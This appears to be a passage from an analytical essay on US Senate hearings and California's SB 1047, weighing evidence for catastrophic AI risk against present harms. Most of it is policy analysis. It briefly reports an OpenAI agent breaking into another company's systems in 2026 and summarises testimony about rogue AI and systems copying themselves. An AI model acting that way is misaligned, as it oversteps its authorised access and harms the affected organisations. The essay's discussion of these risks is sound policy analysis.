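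She also had a practical reason for putting present harms first. Setting up a new agency takes years, and she did not want that to delay rules on "real risks right now" that existing regulators could already enforce. When Peter Welch of Vermont asked about the dangers of creating an agency, she said one was that companies would escape responsibility for the harm they were causing today. She told Lindsey Graham of South Carolina that she did not think a new agency was needed, but later agreed with Cory Booker of New Jersey that she could imagine a need for one.

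Several people, including Altman, worried that large companies would end up writing the rules. Altman told Welch that a badly designed law could impose a burden that OpenAI could handle but a smaller company could not. Marcus warned of regulatory capture, in which the government appears to act but merely keeps out "the little players". Hawley doubted agencies in general, saying that the industries they oversee usually end up controlling them. He proposed letting anyone harmed by AI sue the company that made it. Marcus replied that litigation could take a decade or more.

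Hawley's examples were medical and election misinformation, not epidemics. In the Senate, critics who feared regulatory capture wanted an agency designed carefully or preferred the courts, but nobody used that fear to claim that the danger was invented. Marcus vouched for Altman, saying that his sincerity about his fears was obvious to anyone sitting next to him. In Europe, by contrast, Mensch of Mistral later accused companies of self-interest when they talked about extreme risks.

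### Amodei's forecast

The next hearing on the subject, on 25 July, had better evidence but drew only five senators, compared with thirteen in May. Many members were still flying back to Washington that day. The witnesses were Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic; Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI; and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley.

Amodei sorted the risks by when they would arrive. Bias, privacy and misinformation were already problems, and truly autonomous systems that might threaten humanity were further off. He focused on the risks in between, chiefly biological weapons. In the July volume of the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), he argued that the public is kept safe partly because making such a weapon takes some knowledge that nobody can find on Google or in a textbook. Anthropic had spent six months with biosecurity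 experts testing whether AI could supply that knowledge, and found that the tools of the day could fill in some of the missing steps, "albeit incompletely and unreliably". If models kept improving at the same rate, he saw a substantial risk that in two or three years they would fill in all of them, enabling many more people to carry out a large attack.

Amodei's argument was much better than Altman's. He explained how a model could lead to disaster, compared the model with a search engine, as a claim about uplift must, and gave a date, so researchers could test the forecast, and later did. The weakness was that the senators had to take his central finding on trust. He did not say how many steps the models had filled in or how often they got them right. He said that all the government officials he had briefed found the results disquieting. There is good reason not to publish a list of the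 hard steps in making a weapon, but the secrecy left doubters with nothing to examine. The forecast also assumed that progress would continue and that missing knowledge was the main obstacle, though an attacker also needs materials, equipment and practical skill.

Bengio and Russell warned about loss of control. Bengio said that systems like ChatGPT had so surprised him and other leading researchers that they now expected AI to match human intelligence within a few years or decades, rather than decades or even centuries. He estimated that the right regulation could cut the probability of a "rogue AI" by perhaps a factor of 100. That is a large reduction to expect from rules nobody had drafted, and he did not show how he calculated it.

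Russell based his case on how developers build these systems. His written testimony, which his research centre published as *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing* (Russell, 2023), described his subject as how people can forever keep power over entities that will become more powerful than them. He told the senators that the trouble starts when a system pursues a goal that its designers have specified badly. For example, companies trained social media algorithms to maximise clicks, and the algorithms did so by manipulating users. He said the problem is worse with large language models because developers do not know what goals the models have picked up from imitating people. He contrasted this with nuclear power, where he believed regulators had once accepted designs that would suffer a major core accident every 10,000 years and now required designs that would suffer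 one only every 10 million years. Engineers could meet the stricter standard because they understood their reactors.

Russell proposed that the government force AI systems off the market if they broke certain rules, and require a kill switch for any that broke into other computers or copied themselves. The threat of a recall would give developers a strong financial reason to find out how their systems worked. In 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into another company's systems, which might have sounded fanciful when Russell made his proposal in 2023.

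### What the senators did with it

Blumenthal took the warnings seriously. He opened the July hearing by acknowledging the "science fiction image" of a machine out of control, then said that the future was "not science fiction or fantasy" but here and now. A few minutes later he said that the dangers were "not just extinction but loss of jobs". His first question was about the 2024 election because, he said, nothing focuses the attention of Congress better than an election. The witnesses spent the next several minutes discussing deepfakes, labels and fake accounts.

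In the second round he returned to the main subject. He described an AI that decided by itself to make a pandemic virus or poison Washington's water supply, and asked whether countermeasures were possible. He also asked about shutdown mechanisms, open-weight models, and who was qualified to test a model for biological risk. When he asked whether companies should have to report dangerous incidents, all three witnesses nodded. He even overstated the case, saying that everyone seemed to agree superhuman AI was perhaps a couple of years away. Bengio replied that it might be a few years but could also be a couple of decades.

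Hawley's "true nightmare" was a world in which one, two or three corporations controlled AI. He questioned Amodei about Google's stake in Anthropic, which press reports put at $300 million and at least 10 percent of the company. He asked what a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would do to the supply of chips. He then turned to that day's *Wall Street Journal*, which reported that workers in Kenya had screened violent and sexual material for OpenAI for an average of $1.46 to $3.74 an hour. These labour abuses were better documented than anything the witnesses had said about rogue AI. Hawley waited until the end to ask what Congress should do. Amodei answered that it had to act fast, because the biological risk could arrive in 2025 or 2026, with some chance of 2024.

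Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota asked about faked candidates and about scammers who clone a granddaughter's voice. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee asked about privacy and musicians. She said the country singer Martina McBride had to refresh a Spotify playlist thirteen times before it offered a song by a woman. Neither senator dismissed the warnings. Each had five or seven minutes to speak, and AI was already causing problems for their constituents.

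### The insiders of September 2024

The subcommittee heard from four former employees or board members of AI companies on 17 September 2024, while SB 1047 was on Governor Newsom's desk in California. Helen Toner, a researcher at CSET who had sat on OpenAI's board, began by saying that people in policy conversations often treated talk of human-level AI as "science fiction or marketing" (*Transcript*, Hendrix, 2024). Inside the companies, she said, human-level AI was a serious goal, which many staff thought they might reach in ten or twenty years and some in one to three. Many of the same people believed that success could, at the extreme, lead to human extinction.

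Insiders' belief in the danger is evidence against the theory that the companies invented it for a public audience. It doesn't prove that the insiders are right, and they may have reasons to think their work is momentous.

Toner also answered the objection that the science was too immature to regulate yet. She argued that companies that say this are admitting they cannot tell when a system will become smarter than people or how to stop it causing massive harm, and are then asking the public to trust them even though they are under intense commercial pressure. Her argument, like Casper and colleagues' case for process rules, supports measures to reduce that ignorance more strongly than it supports banning a particular model. She proposed measures of the first kind: transparency, outside audits, whistleblower protections and research on testing.

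William Saunders had worked at OpenAI for three years, on a team that studied how to keep advanced AI under control. In *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (2024), he thought it plausible that a company could build artificial general intelligence (AGI) in as little as three years. He used OpenAI's definition of AGI, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". He pointed to o1, a model OpenAI had announced days earlier, which had gone from failing to qualify for an international computing contest to winning a gold medal. He said o1 was also the first OpenAI system to show steps towards biological weapons risk, because it could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. This claim is narrower than Amodei's, which was about non-experts.

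The insiders' best evidence was about how the companies behaved. Saunders said that for long periods he and hundreds of colleagues could have bypassed OpenAI's controls and stolen its most advanced models, including GPT-4. Toner described how Microsoft had released GPT-4 to tens of thousands of users in India without the approval of a safety board it shared with OpenAI. Both accounts weaken the case for leaving safety to voluntary promises, though neither is evidence that a model could cause a catastrophe.

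The other two witnesses cared more about present harms. Margaret Mitchell, formerly of Google, spoke about biased data and about companies taking people's work without consent or pay. David Evan Harris, formerly of Meta, concentrated on election deepfakes and shrinking safety teams. He said people at two large technology companies used a metaphor in which regulators are a bear and a company only has to outrun its slowest rival. Although their worries ranged from bias to extinction, the four witnesses largely agreed on remedies, including powers to look inside the companies. Mitchell endorsed calls for whistleblower protection, and Harris backed a licensing scheme that would also apply to the systems Saunders feared.

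Hawley questioned Toner to check Altman's testimony from the year before against her experience. When he asked whether OpenAI did enough to protect the public, she said it depended on how fast the research went. She had serious concerns if the company's most aggressive predictions were right, and was somewhat less worried if they were wrong. Durbin asked whether the government had the expertise to regulate AI at all. Kennedy asked what a licence would achieve, and Klobuchar asked about journalism and election deepfakes. None of the first six senators to ask questions addressed one to Saunders, who had just testified that AGI might be three years away.

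### How China became the main subject

Lawmakers and witnesses raised competition with China from the start. In May 2023 Altman told Welch that one danger of an agency was that it might slow American industry and let China get ahead. When Hawley raised a proposed six-month pause on training larger models, Blumenthal warned that adversaries would not stop. At that stage the rivalry was cited as a reason to limit regulation, and the witnesses in July played it down. Russell, who had visited China's main AI institutions a month earlier, said that people had "slightly overstated" the threat and that Chinese developers had mostly built inferior copies of American systems.

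Amodei proposed a way to both stay ahead of China and make AI safer. He argued that the United States should secure the supply of advanced chips and keep them from its adversaries, which would give it enough "breathing room" to impose strict tests on its own companies without losing its lead.

In September 2024 Hawley said many witnesses had told the panel that Congress should do little or nothing, for fear of losing the race. Toner called this fear an "all-purpose excuse" not to regulate. She pointed out that China regulated its own AI industry quite heavily and was struggling with a weak economy and American limits on chip exports. She added that light rules might help American companies, because surveys showed that consumers distrusted products containing AI.

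Events in early 2025 made her position harder to defend. In January the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that came close to the best American ones, so the US lead no longer looked secure. That month President Trump also revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI, which had required developers of the largest models to report safety tests to the government. Republicans had also won control of the Senate.

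On 8 May 2025 the Senate Commerce Committee, under its new chairman Ted Cruz of Texas, held a hearing called "Winning the AI Race". Altman appeared again, this time with executives from Microsoft, the chip designer AMD and the data-centre company CoreWeave. Much of the discussion was about chips, electricity, building permits and exports. Cruz argued that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, and he described European regulation as the mistake to avoid. By then Altman had turned against requiring government approval before a model's release.

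Loss of control did come up that June in the House of Representatives, before the select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party. Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, asked the witnesses, who included Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, whether a country, including the United States, could lose control of a very advanced AI system. Her question was as direct as any that senators had asked in 2023, but the forum was now a committee set up to counter China.

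Unlike the speculation objection, the race argument is open to someone who fully accepts the danger. The argument is that an American rule would give the lead to a less careful power. This holds only if the rule would slow American companies appreciably, China would keep going, and being ahead would make the country safer. Toner disputed the first two conditions. Whether the third is true depends on the type of danger. A lead helps against cyberattacks, since whoever has the better model first can use it to find and repair weaknesses. It helps much less against loss of control, because being built in America does not make a system safer if its developers cannot stop it.

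### Three proposals and no law

Blumenthal and Hawley's first joint AI bill, introduced in the summer of 2023, would have clarified that Section 230, the law that shields websites from liability for what their users post, does not protect AI companies. Their broader framework followed in September, when the panel also questioned witnesses from Microsoft and the chip maker Nvidia, as Miller (2023) recorded in *Transcript*.

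| Proposal | What it would do | How far it got |
|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal and Hawley's framework, September 2023 | License developers of high-risk AI, create an independent oversight body, make companies liable for harm | Still had no bill text a year later |
| Framework from Senators Romney, Reed, Moran and King, April 2024 | Put the largest models under federal oversight for biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear risks | Became a bill in December 2024, which lapsed when that Congress ended weeks later |
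| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, September 2025 | Require developers of advanced models to take part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy before release | Introduced by Hawley and Blumenthal, with no vote that year |

Mitt Romney's group of senators wrote a framework that dealt only with extreme AI risks and left out bias, jobs and deepfakes. When they turned it into a bill, even they presented safety as a way to keep the United States ahead, calling the bill the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act.

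The Risk Evaluation Act would partly address the complaint that nobody has adequate evidence. Its testing programme would collect data on the likelihood of events such as loss of control, and Congress could use the results to decide what further rules to write. The bill is still demanding, because a developer that released a model without taking part would face fines of at least $1 million a day. Hawley's support for it is a considerable change, since he had left catastrophe off his list in 2023. His continuing distrust of large technology companies may explain that support just as well as the testimony does.

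### Belief without priority

Senators showed little open disbelief at the hearings, but those who thought the subject absurd could stay away or politely ask about something else. A senator who changed the subject may have disbelieved the witness, or may only have been responding to voters who were asking about jobs and deepfakes. Toner's remark about science fiction and marketing suggests that there was plenty of doubt outside the hearings.

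Congress's failure to pass a law does not settle the question either, because it also failed to act on harms that nobody doubted. The Senate approved the Kids Online Safety Act by 91 votes to 3 in 2024, but it did not become law in that Congress. Klobuchar got two bills on election deepfakes through committee, and told the September hearing that Mitch McConnell, the Republican leader, was holding them up. A federal privacy law, which senators of both parties said in 2023 that they wanted, did not pass. The Take It Down Act did become law, in May 2025, and made it a crime to publish intimate images of people, including AI-made ones, without their consent. But most bills on both present harms and catastrophic risk stalled, so catastrophic risk was not losing out to a productive programme on present harms.

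The timing is better evidence of how seriously senators took the warnings. In July 2023 Amodei said the grave biological danger was two to three years away, and Blumenthal, opening the same hearing, said it might come in less than two. Fourteen months later, Blumenthal told witnesses he hoped the text of his bill would be ready "very, very shortly". A senator who fully believed the forecast would probably have moved faster. Blumenthal and some of his colleagues seem to have accepted that the danger was possible but treated it as distant.

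The witnesses bear some of the responsibility. Altman was vague when Blumenthal gave him the chance to be specific, and senators could not inspect Amodei's most important result. Both men ran companies that sold the technology and were asking Congress to reorganise its work around their forecasts, so legislators had reason to want evidence from someone else.

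## SB 1047 in California: the claim that the harms were theoretical

In 2024 California's legislators had to decide whether the evidence for catastrophic AI risk justified a law. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February, and the state Senate passed it in May by 32 votes to 1. The bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. As the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described it in June, it would have required developers to have a safety protocol and to test each finished model for the ability to cause critical harm, meaning mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. It would also have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk. Developers would have had to report safety incidents within 72 hours and, from 2028, pay outside auditors to check their compliance.

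Wiener gave up two important provisions in August, according to *California's Most Contested AI Bill Is Up for a Vote*, a report by KQED, San Francisco's public broadcaster. One would have created a state division to oversee developers, and the other would have let the attorney general sue over negligent safety practices before any catastrophe happened.

Lennart Heim, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, told TIME in June that the bill would not cover any existing model. Both sides were therefore arguing about the dangers of models that had not yet been built.

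### The objections of August 2024

Zoe Lofgren, a San Jose Democrat and her party's senior member on the House Science Committee, wrote to Wiener on 7 August, urging the legislature to set the bill aside for further study (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). The same week, academics from seven University of California campuses signed a statement against the bill, along with postdoctoral researchers and graduate students from Stanford and the University of Southern California. CalChamber, the state chamber of commerce, which also opposed the bill, published extracts.

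Later that month eight business groups and think tanks asked Governor Newsom for a veto in a joint letter on the site of NetChoice (2024), a trade association of online companies. Alex Hanna, head of research at Distributed AI Research, a non-profit founded by former Google ethics researchers, had a different objection. She argued in an article by the Californian news outlet CalMatters, also carried by KQED, that lawmakers had focused too much on existential risk.

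| | On the evidence | On what should come first |
|---|---|---|
| Lofgren | "Little scientific evidence" of mass casualties from advanced models; safety tests too immature to support a law | Misinformation, discrimination, deepfakes, environmental impacts, lost jobs |
| Joint letter | Harms "entirely theoretical", with no real-world example | Laws against people who misuse AI |
| Academics | Forecasts of AI risk and assessments of capability are "unscientific" | No ranking of harms; they feared losing open models for research |
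| Hanna | Facial recognition has already led to racial discrimination | Banning it in criminal investigations; standards for government contractors |

Proof of danger would have answered Lofgren's point about evidence but not her point about priorities. Hanna's case depended much less on doubting the risk of catastrophe. The academics questioned the evidence without ranking harms. In CalChamber's extracts, they also predicted damage to the state's economy and to research that relies on open models.

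### "Entirely theoretical"

The eight groups were right that nobody had used an AI model to cause mass casualties. But that record came entirely from models too small for the bill to cover, so it provided little evidence about the larger ones.

They also wrote that the latest independent study had found that language models "cannot learn independently or acquire new skills" and so posed no existential threat. Their footnote linked to ScienceDaily, a site that republishes press releases. Even if the finding is correct, it mostly concerns models that develop dangerous abilities by themselves. Someone who wants help with a weapon needs only a model that has the relevant knowledge, however the model acquired it. The bill's threshold of $500 million in damage is also far lower than a threat to humanity's existence.

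Lofgren's footnotes were better, but they supported a weaker claim than hers. To show that evidence was lacking, she cited a paper on open models by Sayash Kapoor and colleagues, who concluded that existing research was too thin to establish how much risk those models add. That is a reason to doubt confident reassurance as well as confident alarm. She also cited a July 2024 federal report that advised the government not to restrict open-weight models for the time being but to monitor them in case risks appeared. Such monitoring requires information that is mostly in the developers' hands.

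After the August amendments, Lofgren wrote again with Anna Eshoo, another California Democrat in the House. Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) told the Assembly's speaker that there was still no evidentiary basis for "such a restrictive law at this time". They noted, correctly, that specialists in AI safety disagreed about the field's scope and definitions. They also said that a statistical analysis had debunked reports of abilities emerging suddenly in language models. According to that analysis, many apparent jumps come from how researchers score their tests. This is consistent with larger models doing better, and if abilities grow smoothly, a dangerous one should be easier to anticipate.

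Lofgren and Eshoo's most useful proposal was to control the physical tools needed to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Such controls work whether or not an attacker gets the knowledge from an AI model, but they don't prevent cyberattacks, which require only a computer. They also welcomed the bill's public reporting requirements, which they said would reveal more about the "true risks" of frontier models. This puts them fairly close to Casper and colleagues' position that thin evidence is a reason to require disclosure and possibly a reason to postpone tighter rules.

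The opponents held their own predictions to a lower standard of evidence. The joint letter called the harms theoretical but the damage to California's economy "all too real", although the bill was not yet law. Lofgren warned that companies might incorporate elsewhere or withhold models from California, and called this "not entirely speculative" because Meta had recently decided not to release some models in Europe. One case from another jurisdiction is some evidence, but it is about as indirect as the evidence she found inadequate on the other side. Wiener replied that the bill covered anyone doing business in California, wherever they built the model, and that people had also wrongly predicted an exodus over the state's privacy law.

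### Forecasting a disaster and testing a model

The academics objected to the "unscientific nature of AI risk forecasting and 'capability' assessment", but these are different activities. Forecasting estimates the chance of a disaster, and capability assessment tests whether a particular model can do a particular thing, such as troubleshoot a step in growing a virus. Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism of extinction probabilities is about forecasting, whereas SB 1047 relied mainly on testing.

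Chris Painter told the Assembly privacy committee that it took weeks to establish that the models of the day lacked a hazardous capability, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2024). Painter was policy director of METR, a non-profit that had worked with OpenAI and Anthropic on safety tests and took no position on the bill. He put the cost at between hundreds of thousands of dollars and a few million, or a single-digit percentage of a $100 million training run. He also said there were still many different ways to run the tests.

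So developers could afford to run tests, but the academics had reason to doubt what the results would mean. Two competent laboratories might test the same model and disagree, and a model that fails a badly designed capability test may still be dangerous. The bill also required developers to judge whether the risk of critical harm was "unreasonable". They would need to estimate roughly how likely a disaster was from findings such as "the model can explain this step", which raises the forecasting problem again.

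An early draft of SB 1047 let developers avoid most of its duties by certifying, before training, that their models would have no hazardous capability. The R Street Institute's *Coalition letter on California bill SB 1047* listed this provision first among its objections, describing it as an application of the precautionary principle, the idea that someone proposing a risky activity should have to show that it is safe. CalChamber called the provision a catch-22, because a developer cannot test a model that does not exist yet. The privacy committee removed the provision in June and required all covered developers to test their models after training.

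Lofgren's complaint about standards was partly out of date. She wrote that the bill would require firms to follow guidance that did not yet exist from industry and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. After she and seven colleagues repeated their concerns to Newsom, Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, a youth group that co-sponsored the bill, replied in *Setting the Record Straight* that the bill did not make the guidance compulsory and that NIST had published some in July. The June amendments asked developers only to consider such guidance. But NIST had published only a draft, so Lofgren was still right that the science was young.

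In another letter, published on 23 August by CCIA (2024), a computer industry association, a coalition opposing the bill called the weapons risks "speculative". The coalition asked whether a developer could ever reasonably release a model without being able to rule out misuse by someone else. Reasonable care does not normally require ruling anything out, and Wiener had told the privacy committee that he wanted developers to reduce risks, not eliminate them. The coalition also complained that the bill would leave cheaper, more efficient models free to cause critical harm. That is a good criticism of a threshold based on computing power, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that the harm is speculative.

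### What supporters said about waiting

At the committee hearing on 18 June, Assemblymember Jacqui Irwin told Wiener that many opponents called the bill premature because nobody knew the risks yet, and asked him what the harm was in waiting.

Wiener answered by citing data privacy and social media, where he said legislators had waited until the damage was done. These examples show that legislatures tend to act late, but Wiener chose them knowing how they had turned out, and left out technologies whose early critics were wrong. They are also awkward models for a catastrophe, because the damage from social media built up over years, which gave lawmakers many chances to step in, and they could still pass a law afterwards. The case for acting early is stronger when the harm would be sudden and irreversible.

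Ari Kagan, speaking for another co-sponsor, Economic Security California Action, made that case. He said the state should not wait for an AI Chernobyl, and conceded that the risks were ones "that current models do not pose but the next generation may". The two main witnesses against the bill talked about costs, shutdown requirements, and whether to blame developers for other people's misuse. Neither called the danger theoretical. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the committee, said nobody had told her directly that they disputed the bill's definition of critical harm. This is limited evidence of agreement about the risk, since someone can accept that a mass poisoning would be a critical harm and still think that no model will ever help cause one.

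On the day Lofgren sent her letter, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) addressed the science-fiction charge in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*. They admitted that the nature and timing of the risks were uncertain, but thought some catastrophic risks could emerge within years and judged the risks "probable and significant enough" to justify testing and precautions. They cited no measurements, so readers had to rely on their reputations. Deferring to eminent scientists would not have settled the matter, though, because Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton, opposed the bill, as did the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li.

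The professors also argued that if the risks really were science fiction, companies should not mind being accountable for reducing them. That is true of penalties that apply only after a catastrophe, but the protocols, tests and audits would cost the same whether or not the danger was real. Andrew Ng, a Stanford professor and investor, made this point to KQED when he complained of start-ups hiring lawyers and auditors to guard against "purely hypothetical risks". The $100 million threshold would have spared nearly all start-ups those direct costs, though Ng also feared that large companies would stop sharing open models with them.

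Wiener replied to Lofgren on 11 August with more specific evidence. He cited Kevin Esvelt, an MIT biologist who expected advanced models to be able to create novel pathogens soon. He also cited an expert who had tested one model and said such tools had gone from useless to "quite good" in a year. He noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had themselves identified help with weapons as a potential threat from their models. All of this was expert opinion, and much of it was about the near future. It was better evidence than an analogy with social media, but it did not include the published measurements that Lofgren wanted.

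He also rejected Lofgren's description of the risks as existential, saying the bill was about attacks on the power grid or new pathogens, not the Terminator. The bill's text supports him, but her description was understandable. The privacy committee's analysis had opened with an open letter by AI company employees that mentioned human extinction, and had recommended the bill as a framework for dealing with that risk. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the third co-sponsor, made the point more clearly. He told KQED that people could support the bill without finding a robot uprising plausible, because hackers or foreign states might use AI to take down critical infrastructure.

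Gandhi overreached in the other direction by claiming that critical harms were "no longer purely hypothetical". One of his examples was a study in which researchers modified GPT-4 into a system with rudimentary web-hacking skills. That is evidence of a modest capability, but the harm itself was still hypothetical.

### The promises companies had already made

Supporters' most frequent argument was that the largest developers had already promised to do what the bill required. Companies including Google, Meta and OpenAI had made safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and some had made earlier ones at the White House. Wiener told the committee that he did not want to rely on trust, because nobody knew who would run these companies in five years or what pressure they would face to make a profit.

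The companies' promises to run tests are good evidence that the tests were feasible, and they made it awkward for the same companies to call testing unworkable. They are weaker evidence of danger, since a company may sign a pledge to please governments. They also lower the burden of proof less than supporters implied, because a law that only repeats a promise adds little protection as well as little cost.

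Suppose developers train five covered models a year and each costs $2 million to test, which is within Painter's range. Suppose also that testing all five would halve the risk of a disaster costing $500 million, the lowest figure in the bill. If nobody would test without a law, the law costs $10 million a year and breaks even if the yearly odds of such a disaster are 10 / (0.5 × 500), or 1 in 25. If companies would keep their promises and test four of the five models without a law, the law adds $2 million in costs and removes a tenth of the risk, so the break-even odds are 2 / (0.1 × 500), which is still 1 in 25.

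The size of the disaster matters much more. If a mass-casualty attack would do $100 billion in damage, the break-even odds fall to 1 in 5,000.

Wiener's argument is stronger if we don't assume that all five models are equally dangerous. A company that breaks its promise to test is probably careless in other ways too, and its model may carry far more than a fifth of the risk. In that case the law adds protection where it is most needed and costs careful companies little extra. The argument still requires some reason to think the danger is real, but a weaker reason is enough.

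### Whether California neglected present harms

The argument that present harms should come first predates SB 1047. *Big bang, low bar*, a scholarly article on how the public debates risk, criticizes a 2023 *Nature* editorial that told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today. Lofgren made the same argument about SB 1047 when she said the bill largely ignored demonstrable risks.

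Lofgren was right about the bill, and Gandhi conceded as much. But a bill on one subject usually doesn't cover others. Wiener suggested that she had assumed California's legislature works like Congress, which often packs related proposals into one large bill, whereas California usually takes them one at a time. He said the session had begun with more than 50 AI bills, about 30 of which were still alive in August. The outcomes of those bills are a fairer test, and CalMatters reported several of them when the session ended.

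| Bill | What it would do | Result in the legislature |
|---|---|---|
| AB 2355 | Make political campaigns disclose AI in their advertising | Passed |
| AB 2655 | Make large platforms remove or label election deepfakes | Passed |
| AB 2839 | Let judges act against people who spread deceptive election content made with AI | Passed |
| AB 1836 | Require permission to use a dead person's likeness | Passed |
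| SB 942 | Make AI companies supply free tools for detecting AI-generated content | Passed |
| SB 896 | Make state agencies assess the risks of generative AI and disclose its use | Passed |
| AB 3211 | Make AI companies label AI-generated content | Failed; the Senate did not take it up |
| AB 2930 | Require impact assessments and outlaw discriminatory AI in housing, finance, health care and other sectors | Withdrawn by its author |

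Legislators also passed a bill making it a crime to create child pornography with generative AI, so it is hard to say they ignored present harms.

But it did much more about some harms than others. Of the five that Lofgren listed, it gave misinformation the most attention. The main bill on discrimination failed, and none of the bills that Wiener listed in his reply dealt with environmental damage or lost jobs. Hanna's complaint was narrower than Lofgren's and holds up better, because none of those bills would have imposed the ban she wanted on facial recognition in criminal investigations.

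AB 2930 is the best test of whether SB 1047 caused the gaps, because it dealt with the harm that critics of SB 1047 mentioned most. Bauer-Kahan, its author, withdrew it after the Senate Appropriations Committee narrowed it to employment, where state agencies were already drafting rules. Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had lobbied on the bill, and nearly 100 companies from many industries opposed it, including the drug maker Pfizer and the dating app Bumble. It would have affected ordinary employers, lenders and insurers, whereas SB 1047 would have affected a handful of AI developers. Opposition on that scale is enough to explain the bill's failure, and those companies would have had the same reasons to fight it without SB 1047.

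Hearing time does not seem to have been the obstacle either. An Associated Press report in the Dayton Daily News described legislators considering an AI discrimination bill and a children's data bill on the same day in July that Wiener defended SB 1047. Samantha Gordon of TechEquity, which had lobbied for AB 2930, welcomed SB 1047 rather than treating it as a rival. She told CalMatters that its passage marked important progress, even though California's AI rules still had "gaping holes".

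There is some evidence, however, that SB 1047 competed with other bills for attention. Irwin said at the June hearing that members had been hearing about nothing else for six months. Bauer-Kahan, who was trying to pass AB 2930 at the time, also chaired the committee that rewrote SB 1047. She described her staff sending emails about it long into the night. Those experienced staff could have spent the hours on other work. It is less clear that more staff work would have saved AB 2930, since its problem was opposition in another chamber.

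The opponents also contradicted one another. Lofgren said SB 1047 neglected present harms, while the eight groups behind the joint letter told Newsom that the bill was unnecessary because the legislature was already advancing bills against people who misuse AI. Wiener said that several of the technology companies fighting his bill were also fighting some or all of the present-harm bills. Their opposition does not discredit Hanna, who sincerely wanted those laws, or Lofgren, but it suggests that defeating SB 1047 would not have led its corporate opponents to support a law on discrimination.

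### Whether one worry crowds out another

Researchers have tested the claim that talk of catastrophe distracts people from present harms. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) report three online survey experiments they ran between February and June 2024. The 10,800 participants were mostly in the United States, with 1,500 in Britain. They were assigned to read five news headlines, each with a short opening text, about existential risks, immediate risks or the benefits of AI. A control group read none. To keep the style constant, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the *New York Times*.

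Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter. In every group of the largest experiment, people rated immediate harms such as bias and misinformation as more likely than existential ones. Reading about existential risk raised their ratings of AI's capability to cause it by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. It did not lower their ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harms, and in the first experiment it raised them by 0.18 points.

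In the second experiment, however, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction for the large number of hypotheses, this narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The third experiment, with 4,800 participants, found a rise of 0.11 points, too small to distinguish from zero. A rough calculation from the published figures gives a 95 percent range from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, so a large distraction effect is unlikely but a small one remains possible. The paper's text reports no *consistent* evidence of distraction, which is more cautious than its title. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, goes too far in treating the distraction claim as simply false.

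Other research suggests that warnings of catastrophe do not compete strongly for the public's attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings of extinction have failed to mobilise people for long, partly because people avoid thinking about death and find exponential growth hard to imagine. They found that concern about AI rises more when messages describe nearby harms, such as lost jobs, damaged relationships and poor mental health.

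None of this measures Hanna's complaint. A survey participant can rate two dangers highly without choosing between them, but a committee that spends an hour on one bill has an hour less for the next, and a group with one lobbyist has to choose which hearing to send that person to. Legislators also hear from companies and campaigners for months, while the participants read five headlines. In the University of Zurich's summary of the study, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones, so it still could in a busy legislature.

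A direct test would compare similar legislatures with and without a large bill on catastrophic risk, measuring committee hours, staff time and the outcomes of bills on present harms. California in 2024 is a single case without a comparison, so it shows that a legislature can pass several laws on present harms alongside a bill like SB 1047, but not how many it would have passed without one.

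## SB 1047 in California: blame the developer or the misuser

Opponents of SB 1047 also made an argument that can hold even if the danger is real. They said that if someone uses an AI model to attack a power grid, the law should punish the attacker, not the company that built the model. This argument was about who deserves the blame, whereas Mensch had compared models to a programming language to argue about where the risk lies.

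Andreessen Horowitz (2024), which had by then invested in nearly 100 AI companies, made the legal case in a letter to Wiener on 2 August. Federal law already makes it a crime to create weapons of mass destruction or carry out large cyberattacks. The firm argued that a law aimed at AI technology rather than at "penalizing bad conduct" would bring little benefit and many problems. It also said that American regulation normally begins when a product reaches consumers, and that companies' freedom to research and publish before then had helped the country succeed.

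Andrew Ng compared an AI model to an electric motor, which can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. If motor makers were liable for every harmful use, he argued in his newsletter in 2024, they would close down or make motors too small to be useful. Fei-Fei Li wrote in *Fortune* that the bill would hold the original developer liable alongside the person who misused a model, though no developer can predict every use. The eight groups that had called the harms theoretical also complained, in the R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* (2024), that the bill "regulates model development instead of misuse".

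Ng is right that a motor maker cannot know whether its motor will go into a blender or a bomb, and liability for every use would be absurd. But SB 1047 covered only critical harms, and its final version required developers to take reasonable care. Precautions are also still useful when the misuse is already a crime. Federal law requires people who deal in explosives to hold a licence and store them securely, even though bombing is illegal.

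Some critics wanted new laws against things that were already crimes, such as fraud. Daniel Jeffries, head of the start-up Kentaurus AI, told Goldman (2024), in *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*, that lawmakers should look at use cases, such as someone cloning your mother's voice to cheat you out of $5,000.

### Wiener's reply to the investors

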